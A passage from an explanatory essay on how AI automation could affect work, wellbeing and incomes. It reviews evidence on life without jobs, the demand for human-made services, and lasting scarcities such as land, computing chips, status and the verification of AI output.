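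These results may not apply outside the camps. Participants had lost their homes, 78 per cent screened positive for depression, and there was little to do. The job was also light, part-time and temporary, with a kind employer. The cash probably doubled what a refugee could consume, but it couldn't pay for a move to another city or a college course. Someone on a generous basic income in Chicago would have many more ways to fill a day. Hussam and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and warn against applying its estimates elsewhere. The study shows that work can be worth much more than its pay, but it doesn't measure how much an accountant displaced by automation would miss working.

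An earlier experiment in Nairobi supports the same conclusion. Bhanot, Han and Jang (2018), in *Workfare, Wellbeing and Consumption*, followed 432 poor people for ten days and found that working for a payment improved their wellbeing compared with waiting for it. But waiting can itself be unpleasant. The Bangladeshi comparison is more informative because the refugees who received cash didn't have to wait around for it.

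### Most retirees do well without a job

Retirees are the largest group of people who live on a regular payment without working for it. Chan and colleagues report that more than 90 per cent of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, a share that has been stable for decades. One study that followed people through retirement found that wellbeing hardly changed for about 70 per cent of them. About 25 per cent felt worse at first and then recovered. The remaining 5 per cent or so, often people leaving stressful or unhappy situations, steadily improved. The study found no group whose wellbeing fell permanently, but it included only people who lived for at least eight years after retiring, so it may have missed some of those who fared worst.

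People's sense of purpose falls slightly on average after they retire, but it often rises among poorer people and those leaving physically demanding jobs with little autonomy. Someone who has spent thirty years lifting boxes on a schedule set by others may find more purpose in gardening or spending time with a grandchild.

These findings count against the claim that nothing can replace work. They are weaker evidence about younger people, because retirees have usually had a career, and their neighbours think they have earned their rest.

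Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees say they were forced to stop working, for example by bad health, a layoff or the need to care for someone. In several countries, these retirees report worse physical and mental health than people who chose to retire, even after researchers adjust for earlier health, income and type of job. Choice probably matters, but these adjustments can't fully account for an illness bad enough to end a career.

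Retirement also seems to worsen memory and thinking. People whose memory is failing may retire early, so Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis estimated the effect of retirement from differences between countries' retirement policies, which don't depend on any one person's memory. They found that early retirement significantly reduced cognitive ability. Later studies found the same in the United States and Britain. The usual explanation is that people lose abilities they stop using. If that is right, the loss could matter more for someone who stops working at 35, but the research covers only older people.

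### Volunteering, hobbies and care

Older people who volunteer report more purpose and greater life satisfaction, and have better physical and cognitive health. In the studies Chan and colleagues reviewed, the benefits appear at about one hour a week and grow little beyond two hours. They are greater when volunteers do a variety of things and feel appreciated. If volunteering causes these differences, people may need far less structured activity than a full-time job provides.

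But healthy people also find it easier to volunteer. Suppose 60 of 100 people aged 70 are in good health. Half of the healthy people volunteer, and so do 4 of the 40 who are unwell. Then 30 of the 34 volunteers, or 88 per cent, are in good health, compared with 30 of the 66 others, or 45 per cent. This gap would appear even if volunteering had no effect on health.

Researchers can reduce this problem by following people over time and adjusting for their earlier health, but only a trial removes it. Chan and colleagues rarely say which of the results on volunteering come from trials. The second refugee-camp experiment was a trial, and its unpaid workers gained nothing. It may be too harsh a test, because very poor people were doing a task researchers had chosen for them, which is quite unlike coaching a football team. Still, it is a reason to doubt that unpaid work would automatically help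 displaced workers as it seems to help retired volunteers with a pension.

The evidence on hobbies has the same weakness. People who exercise, join clubs or take part in the arts tend to be less depressed or to keep their cognitive abilities longer, but depression also makes people give up their hobbies.

Caring for relatives has more mixed effects, which seem to depend on how much care is involved. Grandparents who babysit occasionally tend to have better mental health, while those who are a child's main carer are often under strain, grandfathers more than grandmothers.

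### Security that somebody else can withdraw

The Gulf states have come closest to guaranteeing their citizens comfortable jobs. In 2001 most of them employed more than 60 per cent of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 per cent. Across the Arab countries, public employees report being happier and more satisfied than private ones. But their jobs are also more secure and better paid, with lighter workloads, so this doesn't show that a guaranteed minimum-wage job would make people equally happy. Many young people in the Gulf have preferred to stay unemployed until a government job opened.

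The arrangement depended on oil. After oil prices collapsed in 2014, governments tried to move citizens into private jobs, but many people would not accept the lower wages, and some lacked the skills. When states cut subsidies on necessities and people protested, the authorities often responded with repression. Joanna Bryson's fear that a government could turn off a basic income therefore also applies to guaranteed jobs if the state doesn't need the work.

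Financially dependent spouses face a similar risk within a household. In one study that Chan and colleagues cite, mothers' wellbeing depended mostly on whether their situation matched their wishes. Those who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worst, even compared with mothers who worked mainly for the money and would rather have been at home. Dependence can also be comfortable for years and then leave a spouse much poorer after a divorce. When couples divorce after the age of 50, women's standard of living falls by an average of 45 per cent and men's by 21 per cent.

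Having their own income helps women leave unhappy marriages but doesn't make satisfied wives more likely to divorce. Because a UBI goes to individuals, it would give a dependent spouse some of the same protection. She would rely less on her husband and more on the state, which is better for her as long as the payment is more secure than the marriage.

### Is cash enough?

Chan and colleagues conclude that how well people live without a job depends on whether they chose not to work, whether they have other activities that provide what work did, and whether their society accepts and supports people who don't work. They call payments such as a UBI "valuable but highly insufficient".

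Choice explains the findings on mothers and much of the difference between retirees and unemployed people, but not everything. The long-term unemployed Germans who became happier when they retired gained even more when the timing was outside their control. The refugees didn't choose their group either, but those who were assigned the job did better than those who were assigned the same amount of money.

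An explanation based on social norms fits both cases better, since nobody expected the Germans to work any more, and the refugees with jobs felt more useful to their families. Across 29 studies, unemployment also did more harm in countries with a stronger expectation to work. Another European study found that depression fell by 23 per cent when people passed the age at which their country permits early retirement, although neither their benefits nor their social lives changed significantly.

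The case that other activities can substitute for a market job is the least certain, because much of the evidence comes from people who chose those activities. The job guarantee is the best evidence for it, but it offered a wage and a contract, which singing in a choir or volunteering at a food bank doesn't.

Chan and colleagues' conclusion about cash is stronger than their evidence supports. They excluded trials of basic income because most participants had work and couldn't afford to do without it. The refugee experiment supports their conclusion, since cash had little effect there. But Germany's trial found that cash improved life satisfaction and purpose, though among people with jobs, and most retirees live well on what is essentially an unconditional payment. Money also seems to prevent some of the harm from losing a job. Plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among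 American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets. Within the United States, more generous unemployment benefits reduced the effects of unemployment on suicide risk and self-reported health.

Cash is therefore likely to be enough for many people who are glad to stop working and whose neighbours don't mind. It is least likely to be enough for working-age people who want a job and live among people who have one. Most of the people automation would displace first are in this position. For them, a voluntary job offer alongside the payment would be worth more than either alone, and the job guarantee pilot in Gramatneusiedl suggests that many would take it.

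## Goods that people want from other people

Governments would have fewer jobs to create if customers kept choosing to pay for human work. Alex Imas thinks many customers will. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier describes an "emerging consensus" that people will still have relationships to offer once machines can do everything else. Restrepo's model instead assumes that enough computing can make up for the lack of a human touch, so the cost of computing limits everyone's wages. If some customers would refuse a machine at any price, that limit would not apply to the people who serve them.

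### From cheap goods to human services

In 1900, about 40 per cent of American workers farmed, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, takes this as his model for what AI could do to the rest of the economy. Machines made food much cheaper, but people can eat only so much. They spent the savings on manufactured goods and later on services, and workers moved to the industries where the money went. His argument about AI has four steps:

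1. AI makes automated goods cheaper.
2. People's incomes therefore buy more.
3. People spend most of the gain on things they want more of as they get richer.
4. Many of those things are worth more because a human being made or provided them, so the spending creates jobs.

Imas calls the part of the economy in the fourth step the relational sector.

Two forces moved spending away from food. One is that people want different things as they get richer. Suppose a family's weekly income doubles from $100 to $200 while prices stay the same, and its spending on food rises from $40 to $50. Food's share of its budget falls from 40 to 25 per cent, and its spending on everything else rises from $60 to $150. Economists call this change in what people buy an income effect, a term they also use for changes in how much people work. Income elasticity is the percentage by which spending on a good rises when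 income rises by 1 per cent. Goods with an elasticity above one take a growing share of spending as people get richer.

The other force, which works through prices, is Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. A tractor lets a farmer grow far more wheat per hour of work, but a barber still cuts about as much hair as before. Barbershops have to raise pay anyway, or their staff will leave for industries where output per worker is growing, so haircuts become more expensive compared with bread. If people still want about as many haircuts, barbers receive a larger share of spending.

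Imas cites a 2021 paper by the economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who estimated that income effects explain over 75 per cent of past shifts between sectors and price effects about a quarter. If that holds, spending would keep moving towards the things people want as they get richer, even if machines improved every sector equally fast.

But the estimate doesn't show that richer people want other people to provide those things. For most of history, machines couldn't teach a child or diagnose an illness, so anyone who wanted more education or health care had to pay for more human work. A patient who mainly wants to get well may be happy to buy the same care from a machine.

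Evidence from rich households has the same weakness, because they were also mostly choosing among services that only people could provide. In a 2022 American survey, the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. The economist Joachim Hubmer found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on things that take a lot of labour to produce.

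Imas includes many jobs besides those of artists and craftspeople. He told Patel that AI might take over a doctor's paperwork, phone calls and most other tasks, but that the job would still be relational if patients would pay more to hear the diagnosis from a person. In his essay, he also lists teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and hotel staff, and says that nearly 50 million people in the United States work in these kinds of services. That figure counts all of these workers, whether or not their customers would pay extra for a human.

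His opening example is Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with fewer staff and more automation, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas. The chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats with persuading customers to stay, though only the notes obviously depend on a person.

### What happens when machines make ten times as much

Imas claims that labour's share of income will remain substantial, but not that it will rise or even stay where it is. Whether it remains substantial depends on how quickly people tire of what machines make.

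Suppose an economy has only two kinds of product. Machines make goods without human help, and people provide services that customers won't accept from a machine. Households spend $50 on each. Then the machines' output grows tenfold, while the number of people, and so the amount of service they can provide, stays the same.

To sell ten times as many goods, companies have to cut their prices. If people soon have all the goods they want, the price might have to fall by 98 per cent, and ten times as many goods would bring in only $10. If people keep wanting more, perhaps because companies keep inventing new products, the price might fall by only half, and goods would bring in $250. The table keeps the price of services fixed, so these price falls are relative to services.

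| | Price of one good | Spending on goods | Spending on services | Share of spending that reaches human workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1.00 | $50 | $50 | 50% |
| People tire of goods | $0.02 | $10 | $50 | 83% |
| In between | $0.10 | $50 | $50 | 50% |
| People do not tire of goods | $0.50 | $250 | $50 | 17% |

The workers' share rises if the price of goods falls by more than 90 per cent and shrinks if it falls by less. In computing, the price has fallen faster than output has grown. Patel says the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet the economist Chad Jones found that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling. AI may be reversing that trend by giving people new uses for computers.

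An hour of work buys twice as many goods as before even when the workers' share falls to 17 per cent, and 50 times as many when people tire of goods. But workers do well in both cases only because the example assumes that customers insist on a human. Otherwise, the cost of computing would limit their wages, as in Restrepo's model.

### Why exclusive things are worth more

Imas thinks people won't tire of human-made things because they partly want what others can't have. The literary scholar René Girard called this mimetic desire, the idea that people learn what to want from what others want. Because people with this desire want to be ahead of others, a general rise in incomes doesn't satisfy it.

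In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2023) tested this idea with real purchases. In their first experiment, 118 people recruited through a university could buy a T-shirt made specially for the laboratory. Each wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter then drew a price at random. Anyone who had written a higher amount bought the shirt at that price, so nobody could gain by misstating what the shirt was worth to them. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to exclude some people from buying. The median offer from the rest was $5, compared with $2.50 in sessions that excluded nobody.

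Imas's essay describes this as a rough doubling, which is true of the median in that experiment, but the average rose by only about half. In a later online experiment, 100 people made offers for an art print under the same rule. Their median offer also rose by half, from $4 to $6, in a scenario that would randomly exclude 40 of them. In another experiment, with 446 people, excluding others did not raise offers if participants knew that the others wanted the print no more than they did. So people seem to value having something that others want and can't get, not just its scarcity.

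None of this requires a human to make the product. People can also compete over things that take hardly any human labour, such as a house with a sea view.

Graelin Mandel and Imas tested whether exclusivity adds more value when a person made the product. People bid real money for physical art prints, and different groups read different descriptions of who had made the print and how many copies existed. According to Imas, being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of human-made art but only 21 per cent to the value of AI-made art. He attributes the difference to people thinking that AI could easily remake anything it makes. He told Patel that whether there was one copy or 500 made no difference for AI prints, which is a stronger claim than the 21 per cent in his essay supports.

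The auctions also suggest that people treat human authorship as nearly all-or-nothing. McGurk and Khachaturov's *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) reports that even a little AI involvement disproportionately lowered the art's value.

### What people say and what they pay

Many other studies have found that people think less of a work when they believe AI made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) lists such results for paintings, music and news headlines. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) describes research in which listeners enjoyed and even preferred AI music until they learned where it came from. In an exercise reported by Columbia Business School, participants valued art labelled as AI-made 62 per cent less than art labelled as human-made. But the human label increased the value participants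 placed on art only when they also saw art labelled as AI-made, so the premium might be smaller for someone looking at a single picture.

People don't always pay according to their opinions, however. In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but they didn't have to pay anything. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by either a human or AI, and measured how much they would pay and how much work they would do to finish reading it. Those who saw the AI label thought less of the story, but they spent as long reading it as the others did and were willing to pay and work as much for the ending.

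The most detailed evidence comes from computer games. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 296 amateurs and 180 people with creative jobs to improve simple games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. For other games, an AI model wrote the instructions alone, in one attempt, without testing the result. Buyers then said how much they would pay to play each game instead of the original, under the same random-price rule as the T-shirt experiment.

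In the first of these studies, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. The professionals' games also earned less than the AI's. Buyers found the AI's games more fun, more polished and more creative.

Telling buyers whether a human or an AI had designed a game made almost no difference to their offers. Across the studies, they offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they weren't told and 6.0 cents more when they were. Knowing that the money would go to the human designer didn't raise their offers either. The comparison could have missed a preference for human designers worth about six cents, but that would only have roughly cancelled the AI's advantage.

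This is bad news for game designers, but it is a weaker test of Imas's argument than it seems. An AI agent wrote the code for every game, so buyers were choosing between some human involvement and none. If a little AI involvement removes most of the human premium, as it did in the art auctions, the human-designed games had already lost most of it. Buyers also spent only about a minute with each game and never met its designer.

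Designing the games was the sort of work people would like to keep. About 81 per cent of designers were at least moderately proud of their game, and both amateurs and professionals expected their games to outsell the AI's. After watching the AI design a game, people made better games but took slightly less pride in them.

In advertising, customers may have even less reason to insist on a person. In an experiment described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2023), people rated advertisements and public campaign messages, and gave the text that ChatGPT wrote alone the highest average rating. According to MIT Sloan, people who knew the source favoured human work but showed no aversion to the AI's work.

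These experiments all cover things people read, watch, hear or play, and not nursing, teaching or childcare, which provide far more jobs. McGurk and Khachaturov acknowledge that some people have become emotionally attached to chatbots such as Replika. They expect people to accept AI more readily as company than as a therapist or teacher, because it matters that a therapist or teacher is a person who has chosen to give them attention. That is plausible, but none of these studies measured how much patients or parents would pay for that attention.

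Preferences could also change as people get used to AI. Imas told Patel that many people expect AI therapists to eventually seem better than human ones. He countered that a preference for human company could persist, because people who would rather deal with machines may be less likely to find a partner and have children, but he did not offer this as a prediction.

### Machines that keep inventing things to buy

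Phil Trammell agrees that some goods are "human-intrinsic", his term for things that people want from a person. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he says that concluding robots will earn more than people just because there are more robots is too hasty. He still thinks the share of spending that goes to human work will probably become negligible, because machines will keep making new things to buy.

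Trammell asked Patel to imagine an economist in Mongolia centuries ago trying to predict the effects of automation. The economist might have reasoned that people would soon have enough horses, yogurt and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and the share they spend on singers has stayed tiny.

Trammell made a similar point in a comment on Imas's essay. At any one time, the rich spend more than the poor on human-intrinsic goods, and he thinks this has been true since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet they spend almost nothing on human performers. A rich household in medieval England would therefore have been a bad guide to how an ordinary American spends money today. Similarly, today's rich households show what people buy with more money and the same choice of products, but not what they will buy once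 companies have invented new ones.

Past inventions at least created work for the people who produced them. Trammell says that about half of the value of American computers and electronics still goes to labour, counting the whole supply chain. If AI and robots ran an entire supply chain, spending on a new product could pay no wages.

Imas replies that Trammell is asking what happens to labour's share in the very long run, while his own question is where spending and jobs go as AI makes goods cheap. He also thinks the decline of craftspeople during industrialisation is a poor guide. Most families then were too poor to pay extra for a handmade shirt, but people might do so once basic goods cost very little. He considers singers the wrong comparison too, since many more people might pay for a human doctor.

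His most important reply is that "we don't have any data" on how much more people would pay to keep a human involved in most services, or how that would change with price. Imas wants researchers to offer people fully automated versions of a service and versions in which a person does one of the tasks, and measure what they would pay for each. This would show how strong the preference is now, but as Patel pointed out and Imas agreed, no survey can measure demand for a machine-made drug that doesn't exist yet. Imas also accepts that labour's share could fall to zero if the range of machine-made products grows fast enough and the range of human services does not.

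Trammell therefore has the stronger case about labour's share, because his argument assumes only that people will keep inventing and wanting new products, as they have for centuries. People could still earn a living if he is right, since pay can rise while labour's share falls.

Workers' income could depend as much on how much the owners of machines save as on what they buy. Patel notes that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which builds data centres. If robots did the building, that investment would pay no wages. Suppose owners receive $80 of every $100 of income, spend $20 and invest the other $60. Even if they spent half of that $20 on human services, only $10 of the $80 would reach workers. Trammell adds that people who never tire of owning more capital will save the most, so they could eventually own most of it. Imas expects the returns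 on capital to fall as it becomes plentiful, which would encourage owners to spend more.

### Who would earn the money

Many jobs that depend on human contact pay badly. Women, migrants and people on low incomes do a disproportionate share of care work. McGurk and Khachaturov warn that AI could make human care more valuable without benefiting these workers.

Cost disease may not raise carers' pay as it raised barbers' pay. Barbershops had to pay more because factories and offices would otherwise have hired their staff. If machines do the work in factories and offices, care homes will have fewer employers to compete with. Carers' pay would then depend mostly on how much customers spend and how many people want the jobs. In a town with 100 carers earning $20 an hour, pay would fall to $15 if spending on care rose by half but displaced office workers doubled the number of carers.

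McGurk and Khachaturov think that human workers may earn a high premium, but in too few jobs to absorb everyone whom AI displaces from office work. They expect much of the demand for these workers to come from people who have grown rich from AI, since other people may not be able to afford the premium. A UBI funded by taxes on capital would help, because people with little other income could then pay one another for lessons, meals and care.

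Customers also need to know that a human did the work. In the game experiment, buyers who didn't know who had designed a game put the chance of a human designer at 59 per cent for the AI's games and 58 per cent for people's. According to ProMarket, the publisher Hachette withdrew a horror novel in March 2026 over concerns that AI had helped to write it. If sellers can easily pass off AI work as human, buyers will stop trusting the label, and honest sellers will also lose the premium for human work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect reliable proof of origin to become one of the scarce and profitable goods in an economy full of AI.

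Such proof is hard to provide. Digital records can show how a file changed and whether someone used AI but, as McGurk and Khachaturov point out, not whether the human contribution mattered. An illustrator might spend a week on a drawing or ten seconds approving one. To tell the difference, employers or platforms might have to watch people while they work. If a platform owns the records, it can also keep much of the premium, and workers may lose the proof of their past work when they leave. McGurk and Khachaturov therefore want workers to be able to take their records with them. Proof is less of a problem for a nurse at a bedside, because the patient can see the nurse.

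Imas says his argument works best for rich countries, where people with rising incomes can pay for more human services. Many poorer countries have grown by making goods for rich ones, and AI could let rich countries make those goods at home. A garment worker in Dhaka who lost her foreign customers could not sell them haircuts instead, because a haircut has to happen where the customer is. She could offer online lessons, but she would compete directly with AI, and her students might want proof that she was human.

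Poorer countries may still gain if their own businesses use AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models a developing economy in which formal companies can use AI and informal businesses rely only on labour. In a version where households want formal and informal businesses' products in fairly fixed proportions, cheaper AI moves many hours of work into the informal sector and raises wages by more than in the main version. Imas expects a similar shift in rich countries, but in this model work moves to informal businesses because they don't use machines, whether or not customers value the human touch. Informal jobs usually come without a contract, sick pay or a pension.

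## Land, energy, status and accountability as lasting scarcities

People also compete for many things that don't depend on a human worker, such as a house by the sea. When machine intelligence is cheap, a good should keep its value if that intelligence can't expand the good's supply and if demand for it doesn't run out as people get richer.

For a good to stay scarce, the supply of both the good and its substitutes must stay limited, and people must keep wanting it. New England merchants once shipped lake ice as far as India, but refrigeration ended the trade even though the supply of natural ice was still limited. The supply of 1974 telephone directories is fixed, but hardly anyone wants one. Human services meet the first condition wherever customers insist on a person, and Imas and Trammell disagree about how far they meet the second.

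### Why land earns rent

David Ricardo, the economist who came to fear machinery, also explained how landowners can earn money without producing anything. Suppose three fields yield 100, 80 and 60 sacks of wheat a year for the same work, and the population needs all three. The owner of the best field can charge 40 sacks in rent, because a farmer who pays that still keeps 60, as much as the worst field yields. The owner of the middle field can charge 20, and the owner of the worst can charge nothing. If the population grows and needs a fourth field that yields 50 sacks, rents on the first three rise to 50, 30 and 10, although their owners have done nothing.

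City rents work in a similar way. If living on the outskirts costs a commuter $3,000 a year more in fares and time than living in the centre, a landlord in the centre can charge about $3,000 more.

Cheap AI can't make more land, but it can change which land people want. Better farming can lower rents by letting farmers give up the worst fields. Patel thinks a house is valuable today mainly because its land is close to other people. If few people commuted, central flats would lose some of their advantage, while land near family, friends or a beach might become more valuable.

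### How much of a basic income could go to landlords

Suppose every tenant in a town lives alone, has an income of $40,000 a year and spends 30 per cent of it, or $12,000, on rent. Each then receives a basic income of another $12,000 a year, paid by an outside source. If they still spend 30 per cent on housing, each will pay $15,600. If nobody can build more homes, tenants bid against one another for the existing ones until annual rents have risen by $3,600, so landlords receive 30 per cent of the basic income.

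If builders can respond, tenants get more space for part of the extra money. Because total spending on housing rises by 30 per cent, rents rise by a factor of 1.3^(1/(1 + *e*)), where *e* is the percentage by which the supply of housing grows when rents rise by 1 per cent:

| Growth in housing when rents rise by 1% | Rise in rents | Extra cost of the same home | Share of the $12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
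| None | 30% | $3,600 | 30% |
| 1% | 14% | $1,680 | 14% |
| 3% | 7% | $810 | 7% |
| As much as people want at the old rent | 0% | $0 | 0% |

A tax-funded UBI would have a smaller effect on average rents, because it takes from some people what it gives to others. If everyone spent 30 per cent of their income on housing, total spending on housing would stay the same. Rents would rise for the homes poorer people compete for and fall for expensive ones.

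Landlords could take much more of the money if people had to live in a particular town to receive it. Someone outside the town would pay almost the whole $12,000 in extra rent to move in, so if the number of homes were fixed, rents could absorb nearly all of the payment. A national UBI avoids this problem because people receive it wherever they live in the country.

South Korea is running a scheme of this kind in shrinking rural counties. Residents receive 150,000 won (about $112) a month in vouchers, and 17 of 69 such counties had joined by October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Lee visits southeastern province to inspect pilot basic income scheme* (2026). Sim and Kim's *농어촌기본소득 시범지역의 인구 추세 변화와 의의* (2026) found that the population of the first ten counties grew by 4.93 per cent between September 2025 and June 2026. In 33 counties that had applied unsuccessfully, it fell by 0.33 per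 cent. More than four-fifths of the growth came within three months of the government's announcements, mostly before anyone had received a voucher.

The right to future payments seems to have attracted people more than the size of the payments did. Fifteen other counties made one-off payments only to existing residents. Some of these payments were larger than a month's basic income, but the counties' population fell by 0.54 per cent. Sim and Kim caution that these comparisons don't prove cause and effect. They also didn't measure rents, which may have risen little if shrinking counties had empty homes.

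Evidence from other cash programmes mostly concerns prices in general. In *Universal Cash Transfers and Inflation*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) found signs that Alaska's dividend raised prices, but their estimates were too imprecise to settle the question. American inflation was changing so fast when the dividend began in 1982 that they couldn't find a good match for Alaska among other states. In the experiments they reviewed from poorer countries, cash usually had little or no effect on prices. In one Kenyan experiment, payments worth a quarter of what villagers spent raised prices by only 0.13 per cent, probably because local businesses produced more, which landlords in a crowded city can't do as easily.

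The closest evidence on rents comes from minimum wages. Borg, Gentile Passaro and Hermo (2022), in *From Workplace to Residence*, compared American neighbourhoods whose residents worked in places with different minimum wages. When the minimum wage where people worked rose by 10 per cent, rents where they lived rose by about 0.7 per cent. They calculated from this that landlords take about 10 cents of each extra dollar that a higher minimum wage brings. That figure depends on a simple model of the housing market and doesn't allow for people moving or changing jobs.

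Landlords can raise rents more when aid can be spent only on housing than when it comes as cash. *How do changes in housing voucher design affect rent and neighborhood quality* reports that when the US government made rent vouchers more generous across whole metropolitan areas, rents rose and the quality of tenants' homes hardly improved. Tenants who receive cash can refuse to pay more rent and spend the money on something else. Under a national UBI, landlords therefore seem more likely to take 10 to 30 cents of each dollar that tenants gain than to take all of it. Robots could reduce that share by making construction cheaper, but only where planning rules allow people to build.

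### Energy, minerals and computer chips

Energy, minerals and computing hardware only partly meet the first condition. The amount of copper in the ground is fixed, but cheap AI could help people find new deposits, recycle old cables and design machines that need less copper. The earth receives far more solar energy than people use, so energy is scarce mainly because solar panels, power stations and grid connections take time to build. These things should stay valuable for as long as demand grows faster than construction. The economist Alfred Marshall called the extra income from such a temporary shortage a quasi-rent.

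Nvidia's H100 chip shows how large a quasi-rent can be. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected older chips to become much cheaper to rent as Nvidia's more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. A company renting out one H100 all year would earn about $5,700 more at the March price. Chinese industry sources quoted in TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* describe a smaller increase. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise* reports that even the H100's predecessor, the A100, has become more expensive to rent.

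SemiAnalysis attributes the increase mainly to AI agents and to image and video generation, which use enormous amounts of computing. Memory chips also became several times more expensive within a year. Server makers raised their prices, and some operators delayed or cancelled new data centres.

Ricardo's theory fits this case well, with the old chip taking the place of the poor field. An old chip earns little more than the cost of its electricity when there are enough new chips for everyone. In a shortage, customers have to use old chips too, and the owners of better ones can charge more. Rents for the newer B200 also rose in 2026.

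Unlike fields, though, chips can be manufactured. SemiAnalysis, which also helps AI companies find chips to rent, thought in the spring that prices were more likely to keep rising than to fall, but noted that new data centres opening during 2026 could ease the shortage. Over several decades, the price of computing has fallen by far more than it has risen in this shortage. But demand could exceed supply for years if better AI keeps creating new uses for chips.

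Expensive computing can protect wages in the meantime, because in Restrepo's model pay is capped at the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. If an hour of a translator's work took ten hours on an H100, the rise in the H100's hourly price from $1.70 to $2.35 would have raised the cap on the translator's pay from $17 to $23.50 an hour. If chip prices fell, the cap would fall again.

### Goods that not everyone can have

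Some things would stay scarce even if machines could build anything. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch separated material goods, which an economy can produce in growing quantities, from positional goods, which people value for how they rank against what others have. A spectator who stands on tiptoe sees a parade better, but if everyone does it, nobody sees better than before. Hirsch thought much of the competition for degrees was like this, because a degree helps someone get ahead only if other applicants don't have one.

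A UBI can't supply positional goods to everyone, whatever its size. Suppose a town has 1,000 families and 100 houses with a sea view, which go to the 100 richest families because they bid the most. The government then introduces a 20 per cent tax and pays each family $12,000. A family that earned *Y* now has 0.8*Y* + $12,000, so the 100 richest families are still the richest and still get the houses.

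But the price may change. The hundredth family only has to outbid the next family down, whose income might have fallen from $200,000 to $172,000. The UBI could therefore make a sea view cheaper without giving one to any more families. Even the universal high income that Musk predicts couldn't give everyone a better home than most other people have.

Positional goods meet the first condition almost by definition. Demand for them should also last, since experiments by Imas and Madarász suggest that people value having what others want and can't get. But AI could make particular positional goods less valuable. An AI tutor might teach as well as a famous university, though it couldn't make the university's degree more exclusive. If well-paid graduate jobs disappeared, people would have one less reason to want that degree.

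Status is less limited than sea views, because people can create new ways to rank themselves. A mediocre accountant may be the best chess player in the village. Some rankings matter to far more people than others, though, so new clubs and games wouldn't fully replace the status of a respected career.

### Checking the work and answering for it

Catalini and colleagues argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, checking it will become the scarce part. The cost of automating a task falls as computing improves, but they expect the cost of verifying the result to depend on human time. Suppose an AI system drafts 100 contracts an hour, and a firm's only lawyer needs an hour to check each one. In an eight-hour day the system drafts 800 contracts and the lawyer can check eight, so the firm has to either hold back the other 792 or sell them unchecked.

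A firm may be tempted to sell AI work that no one has checked, because it keeps the revenue while its customers bear much of the harm from mistakes. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect high pay for people who can check AI's work or who agree to take responsibility for it.

They also think people with enough experience to check AI's work could become scarcer. Lawyers, for example, learn to spot bad contracts by drafting simple ones early in their careers. If firms automate that work, they save money now but train fewer of the experts they will need later. Hiring of young people into jobs exposed to AI has fallen, which makes this a realistic concern. Senior staff who record their judgements to train AI may also be helping to replace themselves.

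But software can do some of the checking. AI systems can write mathematical proofs in a formal language, and a separate program called a proof checker can then test whether every step follows from the ones before it. The checker applies the same rules however clever or careless the author was. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal theorem means what people think it means, but that may take an hour when reading the whole proof would take months.

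The same method can show that software matches a written specification, but not that the specification is right. A payroll program could provably follow its rules and still underpay people because whoever wrote the rules forgot about overtime.

Many kinds of work have no exact rules to check against, so companies may ask one AI system to review another's work. Catalini and colleagues warn that this gives false confidence if both systems have the same blind spots. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in one report out of 100. A reviewer that catches nine out of ten of these mistakes would let through one bad report in 1,000. If the reviewer shares the first AI's blind spots and catches only two out of ten, it would let through eight. Human reviewers also miss mistakes, especially when they have hundreds of reports to read.

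Verification is therefore likely to become easy in mathematics and much of programming, but to stay difficult where people can discover mistakes only by waiting. Greater intelligence doesn't let anyone directly observe today how a new building material will hold up over 30 years, though good simulations might make the wait less necessary.

Taking responsibility for mistakes is a separate service from finding them. Imas told Patel that clients pay lawyers partly because someone has to be accountable for the work, and that licensing rules also keep people in such jobs. Trammell thinks these barriers are temporary. He expects that if political systems that rely on AI become much more efficient, they will outcompete others, and societies have often changed which decisions they trust only people to make.

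Even without licensing rules, customers would want compensation when something went wrong. If one building design in 1,000 fails and each failure costs $5 million, someone who guarantees designs has to charge at least $5,000 for each and have enough money to pay when one fails. Few engineers have $5 million, but an insurance company does. An engineer may earn a fee for signing the design, but most of the payment for bearing the risk would go to the insurer.

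### Who owns what stays scarce

A lasting scarcity raises people's incomes only if they own the scarce thing or someone pays them to provide it. In the town where nobody can build, a tenant pays $3,600 of the $12,000 basic income in extra rent and keeps $8,400. Someone who owns their home keeps all of it, and a landlord with one tenant receives their own $12,000 plus the extra $3,600. If investors expect a 5 per cent return, that extra rent adds $72,000 to the price of the home, which younger buyers would have to pay.

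Owning a home protects people from higher rents, but it may not give them much of the gains from AI. Patel and Trammell point out that most Americans' main asset is a house or part of one. An ordinary suburban house is of little use for building or running AI, and the newly rich are unlikely to compete for one. Owners of beachfront land or a good site for a power station may do much better.

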